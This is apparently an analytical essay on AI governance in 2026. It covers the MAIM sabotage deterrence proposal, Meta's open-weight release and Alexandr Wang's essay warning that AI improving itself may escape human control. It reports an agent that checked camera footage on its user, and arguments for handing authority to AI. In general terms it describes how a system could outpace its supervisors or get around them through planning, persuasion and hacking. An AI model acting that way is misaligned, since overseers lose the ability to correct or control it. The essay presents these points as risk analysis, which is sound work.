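**It is unclear what should trigger sabotage.** A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursive self-improvement as the limit, meaning AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact limit. American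 generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

Recursive self-improvement is a better trigger than a vague term like "human-level AI", but it is still hard to apply. Companies can hand research over to AI gradually, and an outsider could easily miss when people stopped making the important decisions. The comparison with cyberattacks is also weak, because a blackout is obvious as soon as it happens.

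**Sabotage could start a war.** Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare attack American data centres, because the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that building superintelligence already invites conflict, and that agreed steps of escalation give both sides a chance to stop early. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left will be a missile attack.

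Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite, making America's AI industry more resilient so that the country could withstand an attack without having to strike first. A government will find this advice easier to accept, since few leaders would deliberately leave their most valuable industry open to sabotage.

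MAIM is most convincing as a warning that a government close to superintelligence should expect its rivals to consider sabotage, whether or not anyone has agreed on rules. It is much less certain that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace.

### Can the United States win without dominating?

Wang told Trump that America must win and, six weeks later, co-wrote a paper warning that an attempt to dominate could lead to attack. The two sets of proposals are mostly compatible, because a country can use AI to strengthen its economy and army without trying to disarm everyone else. Wang asked for cheaper energy, better government data and faster adoption of AI, but never for a secret government project to build superintelligence. Competitiveness is one of the paper's three parts.

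Wang's April testimony is harder to reconcile with the paper. He gave it a month after publication, but it contains nothing about superintelligence, sabotage or deterrence. He titled his first group of recommendations "Dominate" and approvingly quoted Trump's policy of enhancing America's "global AI dominance". By the paper's logic, this language is dangerous because Chinese officials have to judge American intentions partly by what influential Americans tell their government.

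Wang also urged the United States to keep China out of an international network of government AI safety institutes, which he wanted to use to spread American testing standards. This proposal conflicts more directly with the paper, because MAIM becomes more stable if the two countries can agree on what counts as a dangerous project and check on each other. A shared forum for measuring what AI can do would be a natural place to start. Excluding China may help American companies set the standards, but it makes the paper's plan harder to carry out.

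### What became of the argument at Meta

At Meta, Wang has competed with China mainly over open-weight models. Chinese companies had dominated these for about two years when Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, three days after the closed model Muse Wonder. Wang called it "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

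Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A computer must still hold all of them in memory. At one byte per parameter, that takes 816 gigabytes, which would fit on two of Apple's most powerful Mac Studio desktops, with about a terabyte of memory between them. Meta designed the model for coding and long tasks, and many developers can use it for free, although the licence limits some commercial uses.

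The word "US" in Wang's claim excludes the strongest competition. The Straits Times names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the models widely considered the leaders. Meta said its own matched and sometimes beat them, a more modest claim than being ahead. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese. Meta also used Chinese models to train the first Muse Spark.

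Releasing Muse Spark Open fits one part of Wang's 2025 testimony. He warned that many countries would soon have to choose between American and Chinese AI, and said the United States had lost a similar contest over 5G networks by promoting its technology too little. A free American model gives those countries another option. But Chinese companies can also download and learn from it, so it does little to keep the United States ahead.

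It is also hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for guarding the parameters of dangerous models. Once Meta publishes a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, and users can try to remove the safeguards. Meta says that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. The risk may well be acceptable for a model somewhat behind the best, but the same policy would be much harder to defend for the superintelligence that Wang's division aims to build.

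## The November 2026 warning about losing control

On 22 November 2026 Wang published an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving". He warned that people would probably be unable to control AI that could improve itself without limits. Although he headed a division named after superintelligence, his essay gave opponents of the technology some of their best quotations. Lichtenberg (2026) cites a count of more than 8 million views in the essay's first half-day in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*.

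### The proof that prompted the essay

Two days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* above 1 is the sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is ½. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating that total is off by at most about 1.1 million.

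The proof filled about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *« La superintelligence arrive »* (Sola, 2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library used several checking systems the next day to confirm that it proves the intended statement. Some newspapers were still calling it an unchecked claim two days later. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

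Wang called the result "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and wrote that it came with the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand". The result is very strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but weaker evidence of what it can do alone, because Alpöge guided Claude through the work.

### From mathematics to every other field

Wang sees the proof as the latest in a series of rapid advances. In his account, as summarised in Kanchwala's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, models began to ace the AIME, an American contest for high-school students, in December 2024. Since then, in his view, they have nearly solved coding and become powerful at hacking and at working as agents. He concludes that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps AI from far surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing,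 and experimentation".

He may be underrating those obstacles. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can easily try an idea, find the error and try again. Sola points out that a health policy has to work on real bodies and through real institutions, and that no program can check it in advance. Wang also wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". That may be a fair comparison of intellectual difficulty, but the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, so the bomb is a good example of practical obstacles being the hard part.

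AI research is better suited to automation than medicine because much of it consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. Wang calls AI research far less demanding than solving the Riemann hypothesis, and the rest of his warning depends on his prediction that models will automate all of it.

### What happens when AI improves AI

The idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that leads to better AI, long predates the technology. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design an even better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

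How fast this would go depends heavily on experiments. Suppose a new model takes twelve months, six for thinking and programming and six for training runs and tests. An AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to 6.6 months. Even if it did that part instantly, the model would still take six months. Cutting the time further would require more computing power, or learning the same things from fewer or smaller experiments. AI might well manage to learn as much from less experimentation, but Wang lists experimentation as an obstacle, so the pace cannot depend on intelligence alone.

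Some acceleration has already happened. METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the speed-up, or nearly ten extra months of progress in a year, to AI help with writing code. Salvaggio has doubts about the figure because Anthropic commissioned the report and withheld the most useful evidence from publication, and METR itself described the estimate as very uncertain. Even if the estimate is right, people at Anthropic were still directing the research, so this was some way short of the unlimited acceleration that Wang fears.

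Unlimited recursive self-improvement threatens human control because people may be unable to supervise it. Researchers now supervise a model by testing it, reading its code and deciding what to change before they train the next one. If AI does all of this much faster than people can follow, they have to rely on one AI to check another. A fault in the first model's goals could then pass to its successors before anybody notices. Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He thought it equally hard to imagine controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

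The figure of 1,000 doesn't mean much, because there is no unit of intelligence to multiply. But the worry doesn't depend on that figure, since a system would only need to be good enough at planning, persuasion and hacking to get around the people in charge of it. That could happen long before it was superior in every field.

Wang had shared a version of this fear before the proof. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, treated the risk of losing control of AI as a reason not to race to build it. By November he thought less time was left, and he wrote that what humanity does "over the next year" will have great consequences.

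### What Wang proposed

Wang wants faster work on safety, security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend). He also wants the industry to think about "how we progress thoughtfully" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only task is to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He would rather have technology that gives everyone more control over their own lives, which he thinks probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

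Wang stated an aim without much of a plan. He set no limit on how much research AI should do without supervision, and he asked for no particular law. He doubts that people could control recursive self-improvement if it were *fully unconstrained*, which leaves room for a constrained kind, so Wikipedia stretches his words when it says that he supports a ban. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the essay does not call for a halt.

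The essay's title also fits poorly with its criticism of fatalism, because if superintelligence is arriving, it is odd to blame others for thinking it inevitable. After the first reactions, Wang explained, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," and added that leadership mattered more than ever. He could mean that companies need not build superintelligence at all, or that they can build it without losing control. The second reading fits his job better. It is also closer to the view he had called lazy, though he adds the question of who should be in charge afterwards.

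### Calls for a ban

The essay alarmed commentators on both the left and the right. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to do everything possible to stop the leading labs from handing control of humanity to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction".

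Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona shared the essay within hours and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. On the same day Senator Cory Booker urged Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement". Ansari already had a bill to support, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. Faisal describes its main terms:

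- It would freeze the training, fine-tuning and release of models built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and has written safety rules.
- It would ban superintelligence permanently.
- People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's freeze would probably stop Wang's lab from training anything near the frontier, since Meta had already passed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 with its largest Llama 3.1 model. Neither chamber's version of the bill had got through committee when Wang wrote. President Trump, whom Wang had urged in 2025 to win the "AI war", has favoured American dominance over a slowdown.

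Ansari and Booker could fairly quote Wang on the danger, but not claim his support for their remedy. Still, if the head of a leading lab thinks people would probably lose control of such a system, it is natural to ask why anyone should be allowed to build one. Wang answers that a better path exists, but he has not yet described it in enough detail for a legislator to compare it with a ban.

### The quarrel over a handover

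Wang's sentence about a "handover" also drew him into a dispute between the labs. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. They argue, much as supporters of self-driving cars do, that once an AI prevents more deaths than a human decision-maker does, more people will die if the human stays in charge.

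Mills quoted Wang's sentence alongside a remark that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had made earlier that month: "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither man had named Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, he had also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

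Amodei answered the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He called the first "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*) and considered the second often desirable. He added that AI may need limits on how independently it builds the next AI, which is very close to Wang's own concern.

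The distinction is sound for cars and cancer drugs, but it is harder to apply to Amodei's own example of AI distributing resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Many small delegations, each sensible, may also leave nobody who understands the system well enough to overrule it. For example, a company that lets AI make its purchasing decisions may outcompete one that waits for managers, and a ministry may then need AI to regulate both.

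Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI safety, makes a related objection to everyone in this debate. He also opposes a handover, but writes in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He expects strong pressure to hand over power once superintelligence exists, and he thinks every known alternative looks even worse in some way. If nobody can find a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what people intend, he argues, it would be close to insane to keep trying to build one. He was writing about the debate in general, but the objection applies directly to Wang's essay.

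*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products or facing the hard questions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with him. Amodei spoke of chief executives, and Wang is not one, but Wang's line was among those that had started the argument, and the charge can be tested against what Meta does.

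### What Meta was doing

Wang gave two examples in Meta's defence when he replied to Favreau. The first was that Meta had delayed Muse for months. Faisal reports that the delay was over safety concerns. But in his October interview with Senra, which Huxiu published in Chinese, Wang had said the seven months of work on the Muse agent went into making it reliable.

The two explanations can overlap. In the same interview, Wang said that Friedman, an early user of OpenClaw, the agent that inspired Muse, had told it he wanted to drink more water. It began checking camera footage to see whether he did, and praised him when he had. Wang described Friedman's experience as both exciting and frightening. An unreliable agent with that much access to someone's life is also unsafe. But fixing unreliability is ordinary product work that any careful company would do before a launch. If these are the months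 Wang had in mind, the delay shows that Meta will wait for a product to work properly, but not that it would hold back a dangerous model that worked well.

His second example was a call by Zuckerberg for all labs, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority of compute towards serving people and customers" and not to recursive self-improvement. Someone could at least check whether labs follow this rule. But it limits the share of compute used for self-improvement, not the amount. Meta expects capital spending of about $140 billion this year, and a tenth of a budget that size would still be $14 billion. The two uses also overlap, because a coding agent that Meta sells to customers can help its own engineers build the next Muse. And the rule would constrain Meta less than its rivals, since Meta has billions of users to serve.

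Meta used to describe AI self-improvement as good news. *Personal Superintelligence*, its open letter from the summer of 2025, mentions "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" as a sign that superintelligence was in sight. Zuckerberg was still optimistic on 10 August 2026, when he published the essay "The Future is for Everyone". He complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom" and could not see why people who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. He proposed treating each danger as a question of "achieving the right balance of power", as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He thinks the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone, so that no company or government can use it to dominate the rest.

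Platformer pointed out that Zuckerberg's policy proposals matched Meta's commercial interests. The proposals included faster approval for data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation (training a model on the outputs of another company's model). Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy".

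A bigger difficulty is that Zuckerberg fears a few people will control AI and use it against everyone else, while Wang fears nobody will control it. Spreading AI widely is a reasonable answer to the first fear. But if one laboratory full of experts cannot keep a superintelligence in check, a billion users with one each are unlikely to do better. Both men want people to have more power over their own lives, but Zuckerberg's method only works if someone first solves the control problem in Wang's essay.

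Wang and Zuckerberg also seem to differ on how the labs should act together. Wang says the whole industry probably has to change course. In September, when Amodei called for a global slowdown and Altman backed him, Zuckerberg refused. According to Kanchwala, Wang does not say whether Meta is on the "default path". Zuckerberg's refusal suggests it is, although his rule on computing power would be a modest step away from that path if other labs joined.

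Wang told Favreau that Meta invests more in safety every day and has "rigorous processes" for making each step safe. But Meta wrote its own thresholds for releasing Muse Spark Open and judged for itself that the model met them, so outsiders have to trust the company a good deal. Amodei has proposed letting independent evaluators work inside the labs with access like an employee's, and Altman promised to do the same. It would be natural for Wang to commit to this too, given how little time he thinks is left.

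OpenAI has made a more specific proposal since Wang's essay and his reply to Favreau. In November it published figures on the perplexity of its models and asked other labs to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to capability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Accepting this would commit Meta to far more than Wang's essay or reply does, because Meta might have to stop training a better model until it could show that the model was safe. Perplexity alone would not settle Wang's main worry, because how much research an AI does without supervision depends on what its owner allows as well as on how well it predicts text.
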